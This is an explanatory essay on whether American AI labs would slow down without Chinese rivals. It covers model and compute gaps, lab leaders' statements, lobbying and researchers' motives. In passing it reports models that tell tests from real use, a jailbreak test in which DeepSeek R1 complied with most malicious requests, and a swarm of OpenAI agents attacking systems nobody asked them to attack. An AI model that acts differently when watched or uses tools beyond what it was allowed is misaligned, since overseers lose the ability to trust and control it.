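# Would US AI labs slow down if they had no foreign rivals?

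## What the question asks and why it cannot be tested directly

American AI companies and officials use some version of "If we don't build it, China will" when people ask them to slow the development of artificial intelligence. The argument is that advanced AI is risky and more time would help engineers make it safer, but Chinese companies would not take that time, so an American delay would give them the lead. In its account of a 2026 congressional hearing, AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator: "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher".

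The argument that American AI companies cannot slow down because of China implies that without China they would slow down, or would at least be free to. This is a prediction about a world that does not exist. It could be wrong even if the people who make the argument are sincere, because the companies have other possible reasons to hurry, such as American competitors, investors and curiosity, and any one of these might be enough.

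The argument also depends on AI development having a finish line. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, asks who "won" electricity, cars or computers. A few inventors and founders got rich, but the balance of power between countries hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three. Alexander treats nuclear weapons as the exception, because a country either has the bomb or does not, whereas a country two years behind in AI just has somewhat worse AI. On this view, AI has a finish line only if systems at some threshold begin building better successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, so quickly that nobody can catch whoever crosses it first. Alexander, writing before GPT-5 existed, was sceptical that self-improvement would be that fast. By the autumn of 2026 fast self-improvement had become a mainstream worry, and Parrack (2026),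 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives it as the reason that the heads of several leading American companies had called for a slower pace.

### The labs and the distance between them

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level available. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (based in London, but part of Google), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), ByteDance, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Most of the Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

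Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI). Chan adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI. The claim that "China will" build AGI could therefore be true of some Chinese companies but a poor description of Chinese policy.

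The best American AI models are months ahead of the best Chinese ones. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index (a single score that combines many tests) since 2023 has come from the United States. In its data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a similar estimate in January 2026, when he put China "just months behind" (Bloomberg, *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool*, 2026).

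Government testers have since estimated similar lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On hacking skills alone, GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model only four months older. In April, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured a lag of four to seven months for the best open-weight models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten for earlier ones. The gap may not be narrowing steadily, though. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds no smaller gap for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3, and a joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) test found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models.

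By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls the gap between US and Chinese models "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). The comparison uses scores from Arena, a site where users vote between answers from competing models. GPT-4 led the best Chinese model by more than 300 points on that scale in May 2023 (Fortune, 2026). Votes on everyday chat probably understate differences on long and difficult tasks, and a percentage of an Arena score cannot be converted into months.

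Even the gap in months is hard to pin down. Labs release models in jumps, so a Chinese model nearly always scores between two American ones, and scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the answer depends on which of the two is used for comparison. DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025 and scored 139 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 137 four months earlier, and its o1 had scored 143 one month earlier. R1 was therefore four months behind if compared with o1-mini, but one month behind if compared with o1. CAISI also compares publicly released models, and a stronger unreleased model on either side would change the true gap.

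The gap in computing power is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the usual yardstick. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units on satellite photographs to estimate how much power the buildings can handle, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably fill them. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about fourteen times as much computing power. The estimate for Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Horinger is not catching up either, because Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will grow by only about three-quarters, to 141,000 H100-equivalents,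 by early 2028. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest single site has been doubling every seven months.

For the two countries as a whole, Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about seven to one. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) finds a smaller gap, with 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the US against a little over 24 in China. That count is cruder because it includes ordinary data centres and measures electricity, which Chinese chips turn into computation less efficiently. Spending also favours the US. Chan told the committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in that year alone.

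The US has a large lead in chips but only a small lead in models. Chan attributes this to a mixture of efficient engineering, smuggled chips, computing power abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Parrack adds that the leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast, because research does not speed up in proportion to computing power.

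### Three ways for the competition to go away

"Without China" can mean three things. Chinese labs might disappear altogether. They might continue but fall years behind, for instance because export controls (US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China) finally had a large effect. Or a verified agreement might hold them to a slower pace, with inspectors or technical checks to catch cheating.

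Suppose an American lab has just finished training a model and can release it next month or spend four more months testing it. Its managers say they would like to do the testing but can't because of competition from China.

If Chinese labs disappeared, managers at a US lab would lose one reason to hurry. But if two other American labs planned to release similar models within six weeks, the managers would face much the same choice as before. Whether they waited would depend on how much of their hurry was due to China.

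If Chinese labs are three years behind, the managers could give up four months and keep most of their lead, but they might still decline. A lead of that size is worth protecting, and Parrack argues that it is close to illusory as long as another state could steal the model's weights or copy the methods behind it. In its 2026 scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says that a large American lead would help safety talks with Chinese experts, but also warns that the window for locking in such a lead may close. A company that thinks this way could treat a distant rival as a reason to keep going. If its managers expect recursive self-improvement soon, they may also want to reach it while the rival is still far behind.

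Under a verified agreement the lab would almost certainly wait, but for a different reason. China would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that restrained only China, so the same rules would cover the American labs, including the two with releases six weeks away. The managers would no longer have to fear any rival, but they would also have no choice, so an observer could not learn from their waiting what they would have done on their own.

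Someone who claims that "without China we would slow down" can therefore be right if there were an agreement with China but wrong if China simply disappeared as a rival. Of these cases, American policy could most easily bring about the one in which the rival is far behind. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, and cites an estimate that freer chip sales to China would cut the advantage to about twofold.

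### What counts as slowing

Racing means developing or releasing AI faster than a developer would choose if no rival could get there first. A lab that moves fast because it prefers that pace isn't racing. Slowing down therefore means going slower than the same lab otherwise would have, and a slowdown could show up in at least five places.

Spending is the easiest measure to observe because listed companies publish it, but it is a weak guide to whether labs are slowing down. Data centres serve customers as well as researchers, so pacing, the 2026 term for deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without halting development, need not reduce total spending. Parrack's version caps the computing power that labs use for research but lets them deploy AI as widely as they like. A lab could follow it and still build more data centres every year.

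The date a lab starts its next big training run is closer to the actual decision, but labs rarely announce it. They do announce releases, so the time between releases gets a lot of attention, though it can be badly misleading. Epoch AI's table dates OpenAI's GPT-5 to 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 to 13 November and GPT-5.2 to 11 December. GPT-5.1 came 98 days after GPT-5 and scored a quarter of a point higher, while GPT-5.2 came 28 days after GPT-5.1 and scored nearly two points higher.

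Many advocates of slowing down most want labs to increase testing time, the weeks spent checking a finished model before release. But a week of testing does not always add the same amount of safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes the results less reliable. A lab that tests for as long as it did two years ago may therefore be learning less.

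That leaves the rate of capability gain, which matters most for the risks and is the hardest to measure over short periods. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year on its index since September 2024. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.2 alone is about eight points wide, or seven months of progress at that rate, so a lab could stop for three months without a clear effect on the index. Progress can also slow without a lab choosing to slow down, because ideas run out and training runs fail. Parrack suggests that a lab that paced itself might lose no speed overall, because it would avoid accidents that would set it back weeks or months.

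The slogan also blurs two kinds of slowdown. Labs could slow unprompted, each by its own separate choice, or by agreement, because they have promised each other to or because a government requires it. A lab that would never stop alone might gladly stop if everyone else had to, just as a shopkeeper who opens on Sundays may vote for a Sunday closing law. So the loss of foreign competition could make a slowdown much more likely without changing any lab's private decision, because Congress could then act without a treaty and opponents would have lost their best argument. Most people who call for a pause have a slowdown by agreement in mind. Alexander notes that the campaign group Pause AI asks for a treaty that China would sign too.

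### Why nobody can run the test

A proper test would need two copies of the world, with the same American labs in both and Chinese labs in only one. Comparing different years is a poor substitute. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have stayed four to fourteen months behind American ones since 2023, so no American lab in that period has worked with China three years behind. Other things also changed over that time. Epoch AI dates the current fast pace of progress to September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek-R1 came out four months later, so someone comparing 2024 with 2025 could easily credit it with an acceleration that had already begun.

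The closest thing to an experiment is US export controls. The US government restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and again in 2023, and Chan judges that this slowed Chinese AI in the short run. But Chinese labs still follow closely, so the controls did not make China a distant rival. The first controls also came weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that release would have changed how American labs behaved whatever happened to China's chip supply.

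Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to harm. Waiting brings in more data on most questions, but it cannot show how US labs would behave without foreign rivals as long as Chinese labs exist.

Only indirect evidence is available, and each kind has its own weakness. Lab leaders can say why they hurry, but they have an interest in the answer, and people are poor judges of what they would do in circumstances they have never faced. Economic theory gives clear predictions about what happens when a competitor leaves, but those predictions can reverse with assumptions about how much of the reward goes to whoever is first. Mathematical models of AI races add safety to the calculation, but the modeller has to assume the size of the danger.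 Laboratory experiments record real choices under controlled conditions, usually by volunteers playing for small sums. Studies of other industries have plenty of data on firms that gained or lost foreign rivals, though few of those firms thought their product might be dangerous to everyone. Only a handful of past technology races lacked a foreign rival, too few to average. The AI labs' own conduct is the most relevant evidence but the hardest to interpret, because Chinese competition, American competition and investors' money all grew in the same few years.

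## What lab leaders and their critics say about China

At Davos in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, discussed slowing AI development. Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything within a year or two. Hassabis expected that to take five to ten years, and said a pace slightly slower than that might be good, so that society could get things right. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, told him that he could just slow down.

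According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei said he couldn't slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" are building the same technology at a similar pace, and an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce. If America would "just not sell the chips", he said, the question would be one of "competition between me and Demis" rather than between the US and China, and he was very confident the two of them could work that out.

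Lab leaders rarely put the counterfactual this plainly. Amodei's argument has five steps:

1. Chinese labs are building the same technology at nearly the same speed.
2. No enforceable agreement could make both sides slow down.
3. Withholding American chips would take China out of contention.
4. Only Western labs would then be competing at the frontier.
5. Those labs could settle on a slower pace among themselves.

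Chinese labs are close behind on models, though not on computing power. A year earlier, on the ChinaTalk podcast just after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei had explained why he was pessimistic about an agreement. He said no higher authority could enforce a deal between the US and Chinese governments, and he understood that American delegations had found little Chinese interest in talking about AI safety. He thought very strong evidence that AI threatened every country might change that, and he told people who want a pause that their first task should be to produce that evidence.

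The claim about chips is shakier, because the smuggling and distillation that Chan describes do not depend on legal sales. Four months after Davos, Anthropic wrote in a paper on competition with China that Chinese labs also rent banned chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. American export law does not prevent this, because it covers the sale of chips and not remote access to them. So refusing to sell chips would not be enough. Even if Washington closed all these gaps, Anthropic expects an American lead of 12 to 24 months, so China would still be competing, but from further behind.

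"Me and Demis" also leaves out OpenAI, Meta and xAI. On ChinaTalk, Amodei had counted three to five American companies able to make models at or near the frontier, and five companies will find it harder to agree than two.

Amodei said in 2025 that Western companies can coordinate through law in a way the US and China cannot, because one law can bind all the companies and each can then trust the others to follow it. This makes the Davos remark a prediction that companies would slow down by agreement. He did not promise in either conversation that Anthropic would take longer over its models if China dropped out while OpenAI, Google and xAI carried on as before.

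A few minutes earlier, in answer to a question about a public backlash against AI, Hassabis had mentioned competition between companies as well as between countries. He wanted international minimum safety standards and said that slowing down would require coordination. He did not suggest that removing China would end the rivalry between companies. He later said that slower progress would be better for the world, and Minton Beddoes replied that the two lab leaders could do something about that.

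### The case that Chinese competition is decisive

Amodei thinks whether the US can slow down depends on how far ahead it is. He told ChinaTalk that if the US and China are level at every stage, it is rational for both to keep going because the technology has so much economic and military value. If the US is two years ahead, it can perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still lead. Speeding up can widen the lead but leaves less time to be careful, so Amodei likes export controls, which widen it by slowing China.

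Anthropic likewise argues in a 2026 paper that when Chinese labs are level or close behind, companies in both countries feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The paper also gives reasons to fear a Chinese lead that are unrelated to market share. The Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic's own Mythos Preview model can find software flaws and chain them together, and if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first access to it. Anthropic also doesn't trust Chinese labs to be careful. Only three of the thirteen leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round a model's refusals, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious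 requests, compared with 8% for American models.

Many people who don't sell AI hold similar views. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, calls a "decisive lead" essential, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, warning that a country behind on AI will be behind in everything else. It also quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who thinks the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of AI that does not quite do what people intend. Hegseth's department buys AI, so China could affect the labs' pace through their customers even if the labs cared only about competing with each other.

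All this makes it plausible that a close Chinese rival speeds American labs up, but it is much weaker evidence that they would slow down without one. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, the only labs at the frontier are a few American ones, and China cannot match their new models until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic says this would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. It does not say that the labs would use that time to go slower, or how hard they would be competing with one another. The American lead is also still growing in this scenario, whereas using six months of it for safety work would shrink it.

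Amodei's views changed during 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he blamed "commercial incentives" for making the risks worse, set out a three-step plan for pacing, and argued that labs could slow down together without giving up America's lead. US labs still had Chinese rivals in September, but by his account the danger had changed, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. So competition with China had never ruled out slowing down; it was a reason against it that a large enough danger could outweigh. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejected a full pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he also called the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

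### Beijing's reply

Amodei's September essay also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Two days later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry responded that "fearmongering" and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

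The Global Times also interviewed Chinese researchers, whose arguments were more specific, and Stan (2026) summarises them in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said that Amodei admits pacing will need China's cooperation while asking for restrictions meant to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Stan also reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that America wants technological hegemony, but the ministry was probably talking about American complaints over distillation. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry used almost the same words about those complaints on 9 September, three days before the essay came out.

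These speakers have interests too. China wants the chips, and none of these replies included an offer to slow Chinese labs. But Xiang's objection is a good one, and Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised it with ABC News, asking what cooperation on safety would look like if the US restricts China's access to computing power. The US could remove the competition by pushing China far behind or by reaching an agreement with it, but pursuing one may undermine the other. Amodei and Anthropic hope instead that a large lead would give America the leverage to get an agreement.

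### China as an argument against regulation

Critics at home complain instead that American companies bring up China mainly to keep regulators away. American companies have cited China for years. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he warned that restricting American work on areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. A photographer captured his private notes for the hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, said that nobody was going to break up Chinese companies.

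AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) collects these examples and describes how the argument was used to oppose legislation in Congress. In 2021 a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper calling several antitrust bills threats to national security. Former defence and intelligence officials then made the same case in a letter, and *Politico* found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations that Big Tech funded or was linked to. AI Now also disputes the idea that China is unregulated, noting that Beijing had toughened antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent and was passing data protection laws.

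Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official decided it was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

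Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the same rivalry. Anthropic says America will win by refusing to sell chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America will win by selling its technology to the world. Amodei's use of the China argument has also varied. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk that it was "absolutely correct" to object to AI legislation on the grounds that China would jump ahead. In a later statement for Anthropic, he dismissed the same objection to a state law that covered only the largest companies, and said the real risk was selling China chips. The two positions are compatible if the state law would barely slow anyone down, but then the strength of the objection depends more on the particular law than on China in general.

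Zuckerberg's notes illustrate what would follow for a world without China if the critics were entirely right about motive. Facebook would have fought a break-up whether or not it had Chinese rivals, so China was an extra argument for something the company already wanted. If lab leaders use China the same way when someone asks them to slow down, removing China would not change their pace. But nobody knows whether they do, and an example about antitrust cannot settle it.

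A company that would blame China whether or not China was the reason gives its listeners no information by doing so. They should ignore the statement, which is different from believing the opposite. Zuckerberg could have exaggerated the Chinese threat to senators and also lain awake worrying about it. Transformer grants that some advocates of the race story are sincere. (Its main funder has close links with Anthropic, as it discloses, though the article counts Amodei among the people who spread the story.)

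The lobbying record is better evidence about how rivalry with China affects legislation. Companies invoke China because it works on legislators. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington, attaching the word China to anything can get it done. Without China as a rival, opponents of SB 1047 would have lost one of their best arguments. So even if companies use the argument purely cynically, its use suggests that a slowdown by agreement would be easier to pass if China were not a rival.

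Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said it was the only frontier lab to refuse service to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Turning away customers suggests that Anthropic's concern about China is genuine, but it does not show how fast Anthropic would go without that concern. Amodei's admission that commercial competition makes AI riskier is also awkward for a chief executive. But a speed limit on every lab can benefit the one in front. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei's admission but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

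### Whether there is a race to win

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue against the idea of a race itself. Like Scott Alexander, they see no finish line, and they add that leads do not last because knowledge leaks. OpenAI kept its o1 methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek soon had its own version. Customers switch easily between models, so being first does not lock them in. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but those depend on factories and on skills that are hard to copy. They also doubt that recursive self-improvement would make an AI lead permanent, since they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. They wrote in May 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei says began that summer, so this part of their case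 now looks weaker than the rest.

Anthropic agrees with its critics that there is no finish line. Its paper warns that the word "race" falsely implies one, and describes an ongoing contest instead. Both sides also agree that Chinese labs learn a great deal from American models. If Chinese labs depend on copying, an American slowdown would slow them too, at least once they had caught up with whatever they could copy. America would then lose some of its lead, but China would not overtake it. Anthropic does not draw this implication.

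Still, showing that the race is an illusion would not show that labs would slow down without it. People react to imagined threats as strongly as to real ones. Arbel and Tokson worry about this too, because each country sees the other's spending as proof of a race.

Without policies built on the idea of a race, they expect that "normal competitive pressures would continue to hold" and development would not stall, but labs would spend more time on testing and safeguards, "if only to avoid liability". In their account, then, the law would cause much of the slowdown. They say the race either puts labs under real pressure or gives a "convenient alibi" to labs that neglect safety, and they do not choose between the two. If China dropped out, labs under real pressure would use some of the extra time, while labs using the race as an alibi would carry on at the same speed.

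## Mission, ambition and curiosity as reasons to go fast

If some labs use China as an excuse, they must have other reasons for going fast. One way to find those reasons is to imagine a lab with no competitors, Chinese or American, and ask why its leaders would still want to finish soon. Some of the motives that lab leaders describe would still apply, while others make sense only if someone else is building AI too.

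### Cures and the cost of waiting

Amodei wants AI soon largely for medical reasons. He started out as a biologist, and wrote in November 2026 that he moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up the search for treatments. That September, he had predicted that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He said he felt the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

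A lab that wants AI to save lives has a reason to hurry even without rivals. If AI will one day prevent a certain number of deaths a year, each month of delay allows about a twelfth as many deaths that AI could have prevented. Competition weakens this reason, because when several labs are within a few months of each other, patients lose very little if one lab waits. Another will soon offer much the same model. If a lab has no rivals, its delay holds up the benefits for everyone.

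But speed may also make a disaster more likely, and some rough arithmetic shows how the two compare. Suppose AI would prevent ten million deaths a year, and a lab is thinking of waiting one year. The wait costs ten million lives. If the disaster in question would kill all eight billion people alive, the wait is still worth it as long as it cuts the chance of disaster by more than one in 800, or 0.125 percentage points. About 60 million people die each year, so even an AI that prevented every single death would raise that threshold only to 0.75 percentage points. (The sum leaves out future generations, who would make a disaster look even worse.)

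The argument against delay depends on whether extra time would make AI any safer. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, though sick people need cures as urgently as they did in 2023. A leader who wants cures therefore need not want maximum speed, and Amodei no longer does. But a leader who expected to learn nothing from a delay would see it as a pure loss, whether or not China was competing.

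Hassabis argues instead that cures need not wait for AGI. In a Stanford conversation published in June (McDowell, 2026), he said that with a magic wand he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the physics laboratory that many countries share. He said AGI might then have arrived ten years later, but specialised systems would have brought benefits in the meantime. His example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind put 200 million predicted structures online for free, and Hassabis says that three million researchers use them. He gave a similar account to the video journalist Cleo Abram, though there he thought the careful route might take two decades longer. According to the transcript of *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, Abram had struggled to find a drug that AlphaFold had speeded up and that she could take today. Hassabis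 replied that most of the work was still basic biology, and his favourite example was the structure of a protein that controls what enters the cell nucleus. Developing a drug takes about ten years on average, so the lack of such drugs doesn't refute him, but nobody has yet shown that narrow AI can deliver cures as fast as AGI might.

He also told Abram that the fast route has had advantages. Millions of users find faults that a company's own testers miss, and the public gets used to AI gradually. A lab with no competitors would also have these reasons to release models early, though they apply less well to a model that could do serious damage on its first day.

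### Curiosity

At Stanford, Hassabis said that AI seemed to him the most fascinating and important thing to spend a life on, and that if DeepMind had failed, "I would have found some way to be doing this in academia or wherever". He has had this aim for more than 30 years. Competition with China is unlikely to have been why he and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010. Their plan confused investors, they took no salary, and for months their system couldn't win a single point at the video game Pong.

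Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's models, has been blunter about the appeal of discovery. Khatchadourian (2015) reports in *The Doomsday Invention* that when the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Hinton why he continued research he expected governments to abuse, Hinton said he could offer the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was too attractive. Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades when most people thought they led nowhere, so he clearly didn't need a race to motivate him.

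Curiosity would therefore remain if the labs had no rivals, but it is a weak reason to hurry. Hassabis talks about life being short, but that gives a curious person a deadline a few decades away. He also says more often than any other lab leader that he would have accepted a wait of ten years or more. A scientist who wants to understand intelligence, and not just possess it, may even prefer to go slowly, because the race leaves little time to work out why a model behaves as it does. Hassabis complains that progress is running ahead of understanding. Curiosity is more likely to make researchers resist a complete ban than a limit on speed.

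### Being first, and being rich

Lab leaders rarely say they want to be the one who builds AGI, and they come closest when they talk about rankings. In the Davos conversation in January 2026, the moderator reminded Hassabis that a year earlier people thought Google was lagging behind OpenAI. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis replied that he was always confident Google would get back to the top of the leaderboards, and he described restoring the "intensity" of a start-up to the whole organisation.

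The ambition to be first requires a rival, but that rival can be American. If Chinese labs vanished tomorrow, Google would still want to get past OpenAI. If every other lab vanished too, all that would remain of this motive is people's natural wish to see the work finished before they retire.

Money is harder to separate from rivalry. No published survey appears to have asked staff at the frontier labs why they work fast. The closest evidence comes from Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers Silicon Valley culture. She interviewed researchers from the labs, some of them friends and some strangers, for about an hour each and off the record. She hasn't said how many she spoke to, so her findings are only impressions. When researchers told her that they expected mass job losses, and in some cases a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone, she asked why they were building it. Qureshi recorded Sun's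 account of their answers on 4 June 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit.

One answer was money. Some young people in San Francisco half-jokingly expect that once AI does most of the work, everyone who doesn't own part of an AI company will end up in a "permanent underclass". Sun knows people who took jobs at the labs because they were afraid of this. The fear has nothing to do with China, and it would remain even if a lab had no rivals, because shares in the only AI company in the world would still be worth having. But it better explains why people want to work at a lab than why the lab would release a model in March instead of June.

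However, Amodei says that Anthropic's employees have pledged billions of dollars' worth of their shares to charity and that the company matches their donations (Fortune, 2026). That makes simple greed a poor explanation of what they do. The pledges don't remove the incentive to grow, though, because charities also get more if the shares are worth more.

### "If I don't do it, they're going to do it"

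Sun thinks the most common motive among the researchers is a sincere belief in the benefits of AI, including an end to disease. By the arithmetic above, someone who puts the chance of everyone dying at 10% should still accept a year's delay if it cut the chance to 9%. Many of the researchers don't apply this reasoning, because they don't believe their own delay would change anything. Sun calls this view techno-determinism and found it widespread. People who hold it think somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so their only choice is whether to be involved.

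Some eminent people in the field think AI was bound to come. Amodei said at Davos that it had probably been inevitable since people started working with fire, but that how people handle it is not inevitable. Hinton, who by then had serious worries about AI, said in the WNYC Studios interview *Geoffrey Hinton* that it was "far too late" to stop it.

Believing that something is inevitable removes a reason for holding back, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to hurry. The belief depends on other people being ready to carry on, and the researchers Sun describes have people in California in mind. She imagines someone at Anthropic who is worried about the consequences and thinks that OpenAI, xAI and Google would keep going if Anthropic dropped out. This reasoning doesn't involve China. If all the rivals disappeared, this researcher would lose the excuse, because nobody else would be about to build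 the technology. The last remaining lab could say at most that a newcomer might appear one day, which is a weak reason to skip a month of testing.

The same imaginary researcher also thinks that by staying they could at least help build a safer product. Amodei has developed this idea into a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top". When a lab adopts a responsible practice, job candidates choose that lab because of it. Amodei then asks the new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and he finds that those companies soon take much more interest in the practice. He says customers and the press can have a similar effect. On this theory, the existence of a careful lab makes the whole industry safer.

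Amodei insists that this strategy doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that it works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that it would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He is a chief executive judging his own company, but his admission about acceleration goes against his interest.

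The safest-builder argument depends on there being a less careful rival, but that rival can be American. The Race to the Top works almost entirely on American rivals, because few job candidates choose between Anthropic and DeepSeek. Without China, Amodei would no longer fear that authoritarian states will build AI first, which is a large part of his case for staying at the frontier. He would still have OpenAI, Google and xAI to outdo and influence.

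Several labs can believe at once that they should lead because they are more careful than their rivals. If Anthropic and OpenAI each believe this about the other, they will race even though both would prefer not to. At least one must be wrong, but neither has reason to think it is the one. Rules that held all labs to the same tests would remove much of the problem, because a careful lab would have less need of a lead. A lab with this belief is therefore less likely to slow down on its own, but quite likely to welcome an agreement to slow down.

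### Whether motives set the speed

Many of the people who profess these motives say they would like to go slower. Besides Amodei and Hassabis, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, signed a statement in July asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI down if it ever becomes necessary. The signatories chose themselves and the request is conditional, so it doesn't show that most staff want to slow down now. But people whose own motives led them to want top speed would be unlikely to sign such a request.

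This suggests that motives explain what people choose to build, while rivalry explains how fast they build it. Hassabis's career is the best evidence for this view, because his aim has stayed the same for three decades and so can't explain why his pace changed. He told Abram that when OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google had "fairly equivalent systems", and that nobody had expected chatbots to be so popular. Since then, he says, everyone has been locked in a ferocious commercial race. ChatGPT also showed that chatbots could make a great deal of money, so it is unclear whether fear of rivals or hope of profit drove the faster pace, but neither came from China.

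At Davos, Hassabis had mentioned rivalry between companies as well as between countries. At Stanford he called this a "double race" and described the companies' part as "pretty life or death for them". He thinks the labs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by rushing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody rushed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the same term for the situation among American companies, none of which can risk slowing down alone.

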